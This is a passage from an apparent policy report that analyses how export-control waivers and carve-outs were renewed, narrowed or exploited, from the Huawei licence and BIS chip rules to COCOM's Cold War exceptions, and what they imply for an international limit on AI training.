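At the third end date, the firm that kept buying can truthfully tell the council that a refusal would cost it four times as much as it would cost a firm that stopped. Most of that loss comes from money the firm chose to spend after the first waiver. Actual losses would be smaller than these figures, since a firm could sell some chips or run existing models on them, but the gap between the columns would remain.

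The foreign-owned chip plants in China fit this pattern best, since Samsung and SK Hynix kept investing in them even in the year when Washington revoked their status. The Huawei licence prevented this pattern by covering only equipment and phone models that predated the blacklisting. BIS rejected requests to move the cut-off date because covering newer equipment would defeat the purpose of giving companies time to switch. A phone company that bought more Huawei equipment in 2020 therefore gained no extra protection, and its existing equipment was wearing out. Even so, the U.S. Rural Wireless Association told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural carriers used Huawei equipment, and carriers wanted to replace it at their normal pace.

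Investment does much less to explain why the United States renewed its suspension of the affiliates rule. BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications, about a quarter of the number it expected from ending the chip plants' special status. That estimate leaves out sales that the rule would have stopped altogether, but nothing suggests that companies built plants in reliance on the suspension. Washington renewed it because each government's suspension had come to depend on the other's. If the United States lets its rule return, China can bring back its rare-earth controls, which would hurt manufacturers with no connection to any listed company. China's first rare-earth controls, in April 2025, caused shortages that threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

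The end date then becomes a deadline for bargaining. Trump and Xi agreed on the two-month extension when they met in Washington in September 2026, and *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (China Briefing, 2026) described the result as "important but short-lived clarity" for businesses. In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the leaders might negotiate right up to the January deadline. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, but China still extended its suspension on gallium five days after that meeting.

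Under a limit on AI training, rivals would have reason to oppose each other's waivers. But if both hold waivers, each can consent to the other's renewal in exchange for consent to its own, so giving both a veto would do little to stop renewals.

### Waivers that ended

The Huawei licence and the chip plants' open-ended status both ended. Many exemptions under the ozone treaty also shrank over the years.

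In both American cases the holders had several months' notice. Users of the Huawei licence had 90 days after the May 2020 warning, in addition to the notice they got from the public inquiry that March. The chip plants had about four months.

The availability of substitutes helps to explain the Huawei case but not that of the chip plants. Carriers could buy network equipment from other manufacturers, and Congress had authorised $1 billion to help rural carriers replace their existing equipment, although the technical work was difficult. The chip plants had no quick replacement for American tools.

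Waivers can end without a change of government. The first Trump administration both issued the Huawei licence and let it expire, although the revocation of the chip plants' status did follow a change of government. In both cases officials were tightening the underlying policy at the time. The rule that removed the Huawei licence also blacklisted 38 more affiliates and restricted the company's access to chips made abroad with American technology.

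Neither exemption ended completely. BIS kept a small part of the Huawei licence permanently and gave the chip plants annual licences. A regulator may find it easier to shrink an exemption than to abolish it. That could be a serious problem under a limit on AI training, because a single exempt site might be large enough for a dangerous training run.

### The record at each end date

| Exemption | First end date | Renewals | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
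|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary General License for Huawei | 19 August 2019 | 5 | Ended on 13 August 2020, with one provision made permanent |
| One-year authorisations for Samsung and SK Hynix | October 2023 | Replaced with open-ended status | Status ended on 31 December 2025, and annual licences followed |
| US suspension of the affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 1 | Runs to 10 January 2027 |
| China's suspension of its October 2025 controls | November 2026 | 1 | Runs to 10 January 2027 |
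| China's suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban | 27 November 2026 | 1 | Runs to 27 January 2027 |

No exemption in the table ended on its first end date, which supports the premise that governments renew exemptions. There is less support for the premise that they widen them. The authorisations for the South Korean firms became broader, but BIS narrowed the Huawei licence at its first renewal, and Washington and Beijing extended their suspensions for two months after an initial year.

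These cases show a pattern, but they can't be used to estimate how often governments renew waivers. The last three rows belong to one trade deal, which leaves three independent cases. Even a random sample of three would be weak evidence, because all three would be renewals about one time in twenty if governments renewed only 37% of time-limited exemptions. A search for examples also tends to find waivers that governments extended, because renewals generate new rules and news reports, while a waiver that lapses on its first end date leaves little trace.

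## Exemptions by country, product and quantity in chip controls

Unlike the Huawei licence and the suspension of the affiliates rule, a carve-out usually has no end date. Instead, its wording sets limits, which may be a list of countries, a number of chips per buyer or a cap on a chip's speed, and firms can arrange their business to stay just inside them. US chip controls since October 2022 contain examples of each type. They also left several gaps that officials did not intend as exemptions, but that let Chinese firms get American computing power without a licence until BIS closed them.

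### Countries: the allies outside the 2024 tool rule

After October 2022 American toolmakers needed a licence to supply advanced chip plants in China, but Chinese chipmakers kept buying tools from other countries, and many of those tools contained American technology or parts. BIS responded with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024. It relies on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS had found American tools in so many chip plants that it told exporters to treat even one chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the rule covered the machine.

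One part of the rule covers the most sensitive tools, regardless of which Chinese plant buys them. Another covers a longer list of tools, but only when the buyer is a company that BIS has marked on the Entity List for its role in advanced chipmaking.

Without an exemption, Dutch and Japanese firms would have needed Washington's permission to sell their own machines. BIS therefore exempted the 33 countries listed in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*: Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and every member of the European Union except Cyprus and Malta. BIS explained that these governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the key tools themselves. Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation Washington needed most, already controlled them. A firm in a listed country is not exempt if its parent company is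 Chinese.

South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. Whether a sale to the marked Chinese companies needs an American licence depends on where the tool ships from and where the seller has its headquarters.

| Tool ships from | Seller's headquarters | Tool categories that need a US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands or another listed country | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | Generally none |
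| South Korea | Anywhere except China and other embargoed countries | One, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | A listed country | One |
| Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or another unlisted country | Eight, some only in part |

South Korea is treated more favourably than Taiwan because it belongs to another group of close partners in the US regulations. A Taiwanese toolmaker that exports from Taiwan needs licences in eight categories, while a Japanese competitor needs them in only one for the same sale from Taiwan and in none if it exports from Japan. Firms from listed countries therefore have reason to export from their home countries. American firms with factories in Southeast Asia are in the same position as the Taiwanese toolmaker.

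BIS's stated reason fits the absence of Taiwan, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral regime for goods with both civilian and military uses, but it does not fully explain the absence of South Korea, which is a member. Both could still escape the rule's controls on the most sensitive tools by adopting equivalent controls, because BIS also exempted exports from any country that does so. South Korea had a further stake in the rule because it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and two of the three companies that make this memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

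BIS took 26 months to act against foreign-made tools. The effect of its rule still depended on other governments, because a Chinese buyer can get a machine that Japan licenses even if the United States would have refused it.

### Quantities: the allowances in the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to almost every country, with exemptions that depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted.

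BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The diffusion rule allowed each buyer outside the embargoed countries 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, worth about $53 million at the 2025 price. A buyer choosing chips twice as fast could have had half as many, so the allowance would not have grown as chips improved.

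Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,700 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²⁴ operations and ten weeks to perform 10²⁵. An allowance meant for small buyers would therefore have been enough for a training run that the strictest draft agreements forbid.

For larger buyers, BIS adapted the validated end-user status it had given to foreign-owned chip plants in China. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners could apply to build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing capacity in that group of countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies based elsewhere could apply for one country at a time, and their ceiling would have risen to about 320,000 H100s per company by the end of 2027. A cluster of that size would perform 10²⁷ operations in just over five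 weeks.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the allowances were never tested in practice. Their weak point would probably have been that they applied to each buyer separately. If officials had failed to notice that ten companies shared an owner, those companies could together have obtained 17,000 H100s a year. Chinese firms have used companies in third countries to obtain restricted chips.

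### Products: older AI chips for China

Controls based on chip performance give chipmakers a reason to design chips just below the threshold. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A year after the rule, BIS changed the technical parameters, which brought the H800 under the controls.

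BIS had a similar problem with memory chips. It had defined advanced DRAM by its half-pitch, a measure of how closely the lines on a chip are spaced. Manufacturers could fit much more memory on each chip by redesigning the memory cells or stacking them, without reducing the half-pitch. In December 2024 BIS switched to cell area and memory density, which reflect both kinds of improvement.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. BIS now reviews each application on its merits. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, so BIS seems to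 have set the thresholds to fit existing products. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This prevents companies from designing new chips for China to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the H800.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including remote users, and exclude military users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before each shipment. Foreign-made chips therefore pass through American customs, where a 25% tariff applies to chips of this class unless they are for certain domestic uses.

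The exporter's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. An exporter that has shipped 100,000 chips to American customers may therefore send at most 50,000 to China and Macau, which is a third of the combined total. This limit is stricter than Morgan Lewis's description of it as reserving at least half of the supply for Americans.

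However, the cap rises with American purchases, allowing 500,000 H200s to go to China for every million that Americans buy. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but performs the same number of operations a second, so 500,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three weeks. A cap of this kind protects American customers' priority for chips but would do little to limit the size of a training run.

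BIS does not publish what it licenses, because export control law treats applications as confidential. Outsiders therefore have no official count of the H200s that have gone to China since January and cannot check whether exporters are staying within the cap. The tariff also earns the US government income from each sale, which gives it a reason to keep the exemption.

BIS supervises another product exemption more closely. The December 2024 rule lets certain Chinese plants on the Entity List buy older equipment if they do not make advanced chips. Only one company was eligible at first. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the plant is not using the machine for advanced chips. A seller that learns of such use must report it within one business day.

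### Overseas subsidiaries

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company operates outside China. The diffusion rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it, distributors' compliance staff began to ask whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

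Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese technology companies set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere in the region, which then obtained advanced chips. Some of those involved argued or assumed that US controls did not cover the sales. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement still applied. Tech Times says the loophole was open for nearly 18 months, but the dates it gives are twelve months apart.

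BIS maintains that the licence requirement never lapsed, though some officials privately disagreed. The law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the diffusion rule. If BIS is right, nobody had an exemption, and firms that sold without a licence face penalties for transactions as far back as November 2023. Otherwise, the government accidentally created an exemption.

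The January 2026 policy treats overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies more strictly than their parents. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Beijing gets a case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS wanted to stop buyers from routing orders through intermediary countries.

### Rented chips

A Chinese firm could also use American chips without buying them, by renting them through the cloud. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. This mattered little until October 2022, when sending the most powerful AI chips to China began to require a licence but renting out access to them still did not.

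The gap lasted until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Owners and operators also need a licence if a data centre starts to serve such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. BIS will review applications case by case.

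"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That many chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 10²⁵ in five months.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster published the day the rule took effect, advised operators with several sites to assess whether those sites might count as one data centre and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

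BIS had faced the same problem with chip plants. In its December 2024 rule, it told exporters to be suspicious of a plant that makes older chips if its building is physically connected to a building where advanced chips are made. In both cases, a per-site limit gives the owner a reason to present one site as two. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and, as distributed training improves, combine them in one training run.

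The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. The same chips can recommend products or train a model, so officials cannot tell whether a customer qualifies without knowing what it runs on them.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they submit monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Malaysian data centre company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same town can import without one. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws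 (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

### Chips made to order

A Chinese firm could also evade the controls by ordering chips through a designer in another country that concealed the connection. A chip designer without a plant sends its design to a foundry such as TSMC, and a packaging company then encloses the finished piece of silicon, or die, and connects it to other parts. In a letter to BIS reproduced in *Moolenaar* (2026), John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI processors from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo.

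In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packagers to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip. A South Korean report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), describes three ways to overcome the presumption. The designer could have approved or authorised status, the foundry could itself verify the chip, or a packager on an approved list could verify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the usual limit. The list had 24 packagers, six of them South Korean, and smaller designers without approved status relied on verification by these packagers as a fast track.

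A front company could try to evade the transistor limit by dividing the design of an AI chip such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, into pieces of under 30 billion each. The November 2026 rule therefore closed the fast track and the foundry's own check to designers with a base or a parent company in China, other countries of concern or the five newly restricted countries. These designers now need approved or authorised status. Honest designers in Singapore also lose the fast track, and South Korean foundries and packagers may lose their orders. A separate rule from BIS (2026) had already extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

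The decision to drop the diffusion rule had also made it unclear whether the foundry checks still applied. Moolenaar asked BIS in August 2026 to confirm that they did, and the November rule confirmed it. He acknowledged that many firms already seemed to follow the stricter reading, so the uncertainty may have done little harm.

### How long the gaps stayed open

| Gap | Opened | Closed or narrowed | Months |
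|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips with slower links | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 |
| Chip sales to overseas subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 |
| Fast track for approved packagers | January 2025 | November 2026 | 22 |
| Foreign-made chipmaking tools | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 |
| DRAM defined by half-pitch | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 |
| Remote access to AI chips | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 |

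The median is two years. The table probably understates how long such gaps last, because it includes only gaps that BIS has acted on. But it counts from the date each gap opened, and BIS could not respond until it noticed the problem. The guidance on subsidiaries came two days after the memo began to circulate.

Under a limit on AI training, two years would be a long delay, because better algorithms would by then let developers train much more capable systems through the same gap. BIS could also close gaps in its rules on its own, with changes that took effect before public comment. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on an amendment, and any party whose firms were using the gap would have a reason to refuse.

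## Exceptions under COCOM, the Cold War export control committee

The US Bureau of Industry and Security could grant or withdraw an exemption from the chip export controls by itself. Under COCOM, fifteen governments decided together whether one of them could sell a restricted product to a communist country, and each had a veto. In some years of the 1970s, the committee granted more than a thousand exemptions. The parties to a limit on AI training might have to rule on one another's exemptions in a similar way.

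### How the committee decided

COCOM's members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan. They met in secret in Paris, partly because some European governments feared criticism at home. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, doubted that the members had ever signed a founding agreement. They had no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions, and each government issued its own licences under its own laws.

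The committee kept three lists: munitions, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. The committee could add or remove an item only if every member agreed.

A company that wanted to sell a listed item, such as a French firm with a Polish customer, applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked the committee at one of its weekly meetings for an exception, which was a waiver for that sale alone. The other members had 18 days to answer, with an automatic two-week extension and further weeks if the requesting government allowed them. Any member could block the request, but approval required only that none objected, according to the US National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991).

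A government whose request the committee refused could still go ahead by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done so only about twelve times in thirty years. More often, they kept contentious cases away from the committee. Britain, for example, first raised its plan to sell Harrier jets to China directly with other governments.

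Delay could have the same effect as a refusal. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977 in *Export Controls* (1979). In the 45 cases that needed no separate American licence and had usable records, the United States delayed its answer by 36 days on average, while the slowest other member averaged less than one. Requests involving American parts also needed US permission for re-export, and took 189 days on average. GAO found that some firms were looking for substitutes for American parts to avoid the wait.

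### From national discretion to unanimous consent

Many listed goods did not have to go through the full procedure. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987) describes five classes of control based on how advanced a product was.

| Class | Who decided | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| General embargo | All members | Each sale needed unanimous approval |
| Favourable consideration | All members | The committee looked kindly on each sale that met conditions set out in the list |
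| 45-day review | All members | The committee ruled on a product once, and later sales of that model faced lighter controls or none |
| Notification | The seller's government | It told the committee 30 days before shipment |
| Administrative exception | The seller's government | It normally reported its sales afterwards, in monthly statistics |

Notification and administrative exceptions were carve-outs, because the control list itself permitted the sales. GAO put administrative exceptions at about $100 million a year in the late 1970s, and sales that the committee approved individually at about $200 million. Members were supposed to report sales under administrative exceptions every month, but their reports were on average 18 months overdue, and American officials barely read the ones that arrived. For about a third of the exempted trade, the committee could not have noticed a problem until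 long after the goods had left.

### Requests and refusals in the 1970s

OTA published figures on how the committee dealt with requests for exceptions in four years of the 1970s.

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | $185 million |
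| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 137 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 220 | $214 million |

The committee refused about 1% of requests in the first two years and about 3% in the next two. The United States asked for more exceptions than any other country. It made 42% of the requests in the table and 49% of those approved from 1971 to 1975. OTA did not break down the rest by country.

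The United States also objected most often, including in 30 of the 31 cases that the committee refused in 1977. The committee refused none of the American requests in any of the four years. Fourteen other governments had the same veto but hardly used it. COCOM's members were allies with similar goods to sell, so they had less reason to veto each other's exemptions than rivals limiting each other's AI training would have.

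The value of approved exceptions rose nearly twentyfold, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, while American prices did not quite double. But the number of approvals halved between 1975 and 1977, before recovering to 1,035 in 1978. One likely reason for the drop is that the members finished revising the list in 1975, and products they had removed or downgraded no longer needed exceptions. A fall in the number of exceptions can therefore mean the rule has become looser.

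The low refusal rate is also misleading about large sales. In 1976 governments sought exceptions worth $446 million, and the committee approved 36% of that value. Governments withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, or about $5 million each, while the average approved sale was worth about $180,000. They may have withdrawn them because they expected a refusal or because the customer had gone elsewhere. In 1977 the committee approved about two thirds of requests by value.

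### Computers and the 1985 threshold

COCOM began to control computers in 1958, and by the mid-1970s they dominated the exceptions. The value of approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that computers' share of the total value of exceptions rose from 23% to 63% over the same period, but these shares are rough because they imply larger totals than OTA's other figures do. American firms led the world in computers and were sometimes the only supplier, which helps to explain why the United States asked for so many exceptions to rules it wanted to keep strict.

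American firms lost business because of licence refusals. In 1978 President Carter refused the computer maker Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a system to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision the next year, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

*Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives in several countries to trace how computer sales to China went through COCOM. In 1974 the French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data agreed to sell China a Cyber 172, a powerful machine for analysing seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The following year the US government refused to let another American firm, Burroughs, sell China a comparable computer, the B-7700. The B-7700 had many possible uses, so officials wanted inspections that China would not accept, whereas the Cyber 172 was for one task. The French government pressed for a decision on the Cyber 172,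 and Control Data offered to station a technician at the site for eighteen months. China agreed in principle but would not give the technician unrestricted access. The US government dropped its objection to the sale in October 1976, and the computer reached China in September 1979.

Members also competed over which of them would request an exception. In 1978 the United States asked the committee to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 computer to a Chinese factory. Japan objected that it should be the one to apply, because IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one, and the committee approved it.

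Officials also limited exports by computer speed. In December 1975 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that American policy did not allow computers performing ten million operations a second to go to China or the Soviet Union. After about ten years of argument, COCOM's members agreed on a more detailed scheme that took effect on 1 January 1985. Mann (1985) reported in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports* that it sorted computers by data-processing rate, measured in bits per second.

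| Data-processing rate | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 5 to 15 million bits a second | Each government decided for itself and reported its sales monthly |
| 28 to 48 million bits a second | The committee had 30 days to review the sale and was inclined to approve it |
| 48 million bits a second or more | The sale needed a general exception, which any member could veto |

COCOM's limit on computer exports was an early compute threshold with exemptions. It applied to the speed of each machine rather than the total operations in a run, so officials did not need to know how long the buyer would use the computer. But a buyer with several machines below the limit could have more total computing power than a buyer with one machine above it.

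The Defense Department called 48 million a "red line" above which the members had in effect banned sales to the Soviet bloc, but Commerce Department officials said that the negotiators had explicitly rejected a red line and that the figure only triggered closer scrutiny. Officials also disagreed about whether one member's objection could stop a sale in the middle band. Even in the lowest band, governments were not supposed to allow sales to military users, and American officials would not promise that every such computer could be sold. The accord's definitions of terms such as "ruggedized" and "embedded" were also open to interpretation. Mann reported that American industry feared its own government would interpret them more strictly than the allies did.

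A fixed threshold would soon have covered ordinary machines. In 1989 the Commerce Department let firms sell the Soviet bloc desktop computers ten times as powerful as those they could already ship without special approval, according to Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades*. Better models, including the Macintosh II, stayed under strict control. Measured by bits processed per second, an H100 is roughly 300 million times as fast as a computer at COCOM's 1985 threshold. A fixed threshold for AI training has the opposite problem, because it becomes looser as algorithms improve.

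### Stricter for the Soviet Union, easier for China

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions to the general embargo for sales to the Soviet Union. Sales to Eastern European countries could still receive them. The policy was still in force in 1987, after a recession and the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

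The ban on exceptions applied only to goods under the general embargo. The 1985 computer accord, which ended the long argument over what to deny the Soviet military, removed lower-level computers from the embargo list, so they no longer needed exceptions.

The exceptions process also did not stop illegal sales. Between 1980 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computer equipment to run them. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan 1991), the US Congress imposed sanctions because it believed the sales had improved Soviet submarines. Nothing suggests that the option of seeking an exception would have changed either company's behavior, since the committee was very unlikely to approve such machines.

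In 1969 COCOM introduced rules that were stricter for China than for the Soviet Union in 42 categories. By March 1975 members had removed all of these differences except the one for computers. Exceptions for China then became more frequent, and some members thought the exceptions procedure was losing its force. Japan complained that the United States and Britain put diplomacy ahead of the committee's rules. In February 1979 the State Department adopted a policy under which allies would discuss sensitive sales to China with Washington at a high political level, outside COCOM.

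After the invasion of Afghanistan, members accepted an American proposal to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. At the end of 1985 they turned much of this preference into a standing exemption, which let each government approve sales to China in 27 categories of equipment below agreed technical limits, known to officials as the "China Green Line". Over ten years China had gone from stricter rules to case-by-case exceptions to a standing exemption, which supports the premise that governments widen exemptions once they have granted them. But the allies had also come to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and they might have eased its treatment even if they had never granted an exception.

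In 1979 West German officials told OTA that COCOM might disintegrate if it favoured China, because members would no longer be treating all communist countries alike. COCOM survived for nine years after 1985.

### Did the exceptions empty the list or hold the committee together?

A critic could take these figures as proof that the embargo was ineffective. The committee refused one request in fifty, the value of its exceptions rose nearly twentyfold in ten years, and its strictest member applied for exceptions most often.

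COCOM's approval rate cannot show how strict the committee was, because nobody recorded the requests that firms and governments never made. A company that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and a government could drop a hopeless case before submitting it to the committee. The approval rate would be near 100% whether the committee approved everything or its members requested only safe exports. According to Raanan, most of the approved computers had low performance and a clear civilian use, which is more consistent with selective controls than with controls that blocked nothing. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, published in 1987, judged COCOM "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

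Exceptions from 1971 to 1975 came to $590 million, less than 1% of the $86 billion that COCOM countries exported to the embargoed countries. This share is not a decisive measure of how much the exceptions mattered, because the total includes ordinary goods that nobody restricted, and a small sale of the right machine could matter more than a large sale of steel. A better comparison would be with the value of the restricted goods that members would have sold without the controls, but nobody knows that amount.

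Members relaxed the embargo more openly by shortening the list. It had 285 items in January 1952 and 149 in March 1976, by one estimate that OTA cites. In May 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the White House announced that it would propose a complete overhaul (Fitzwater (1990), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls*). The following month, the members cut the list to 78 items. These counts are only a rough measure of the embargo's scope, because an item can cover one product or a whole class. Removing an item helps a buyer more than granting an exception for a single sale.

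The argument that exceptions held COCOM together starts from the committee's lack of legal force. Members could leave or ignore it at any time, and officials in several countries told the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that trying to make it stricter or more formal might destroy it. In the early years, exceptions also helped members keep American aid. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but COCOM's approval of a sale gave the president grounds to continue aid, and the United States never cut off an ally. In 1957, by contrast, one member relaxed its controls on a communist country without the others' consent, and the rest felt they had to follow.

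A shared fear of Soviet military power also held the committee together, and Raanan thinks pressure from other members, especially the United States, best explains why members generally complied. The strongest evidence that exceptions were unnecessary comes from the 1980s, when the committee stopped granting them for its main target and still gained Spain and Australia as members. But in those years it also stopped controlling many cheaper computers and eased sales to China. Members may not have needed exceptions, but they seem to have needed some lawful way to sell.

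COCOM could tolerate a high approval rate because it was trying to slow its adversaries down, and one more civilian computer made little difference to their armed forces. The average sale it approved in 1977 was worth about $256,000. One large exemption from a limit on AI training could matter far more than one of these sales.

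## Why firms with plants abroad seek exemptions and when they get them

Most firms that sought exceptions from COCOM wanted to make a sale, and if the committee refused, they kept their goods and could look for another buyer. The owner of a chip plant or data centre abroad cannot move it. The argument against exemptions starts with such owners. It assumes, first, that a limit on AI training would impose heavy losses on a few firms and the states that host them, and second, that these losers can obtain exemptions. The economics of sunk investment largely supports the first assumption. The most recent test of the second, at SK Hynix's memory plant in the Chinese port of Dalian, counts against it.

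### What the owner of a plant stands to lose

A firm has a very good reason to fight for a plant that still earns more than it costs to run. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and a rule that closes the plant eliminates it. Money the firm has spent on the plant and cannot recover is not a reason to fight for it, because that money is gone whatever the firm does next. Economists advise firms to ignore such sunk costs and count only future costs and income.

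Suppose a chip plant costs $10 billion to build and then earns $1.45 billion a year above its running costs for fifteen years. At a discount rate of 10%, an income of R a year for n years is worth R × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 today. The plant's income is therefore worth $11.0 billion, $1 billion more than the plant costs to build, so building it is worthwhile. A government then bans such plants without compensation.

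| Position of the firm when the ban arrives | Value of future income | What the firm keeps or recovers | Loss from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to start building | $11.0 billion | $10 billion that it has not spent | $1.0 billion |
| Has just finished building | $11.0 billion | $2 billion from selling the machines | $9.0 billion |
| Has run the plant for ten years | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion from selling the machines | $5.0 billion |

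The construction cost has no effect on the second and third rows. If the plant had cost $20 billion, its owner would still lose $9 billion by closing it.

The loss is also the most that a firm would rationally pay for a guaranteed exemption. Lobbying cannot guarantee one, so the sensible budget is smaller. If a campaign would raise the chance of an exemption from 20% to 30%, the firm that has just finished building could justify spending up to $900 million on it, and the firm that has not started only $100 million. Firms that already own plants will therefore usually lobby harder than firms that only plan to build them.

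Firms with plants abroad will also lobby harder than the people the rule protects. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. The safety benefits of a limit on AI training would be spread across billions of people, while a few dozen companies would bear much of the cost.

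Owners lose much less if the rule still permits some use of the plant. If the new plant could still earn $1 billion of its $1.45 billion a year, the ban would cost its owner $3.4 billion instead of $9 billion. A treaty that let data centres keep running existing models would reduce losses in this way, so the first premise is strongest for plants with no permitted use.

### The host government's hold on the plant

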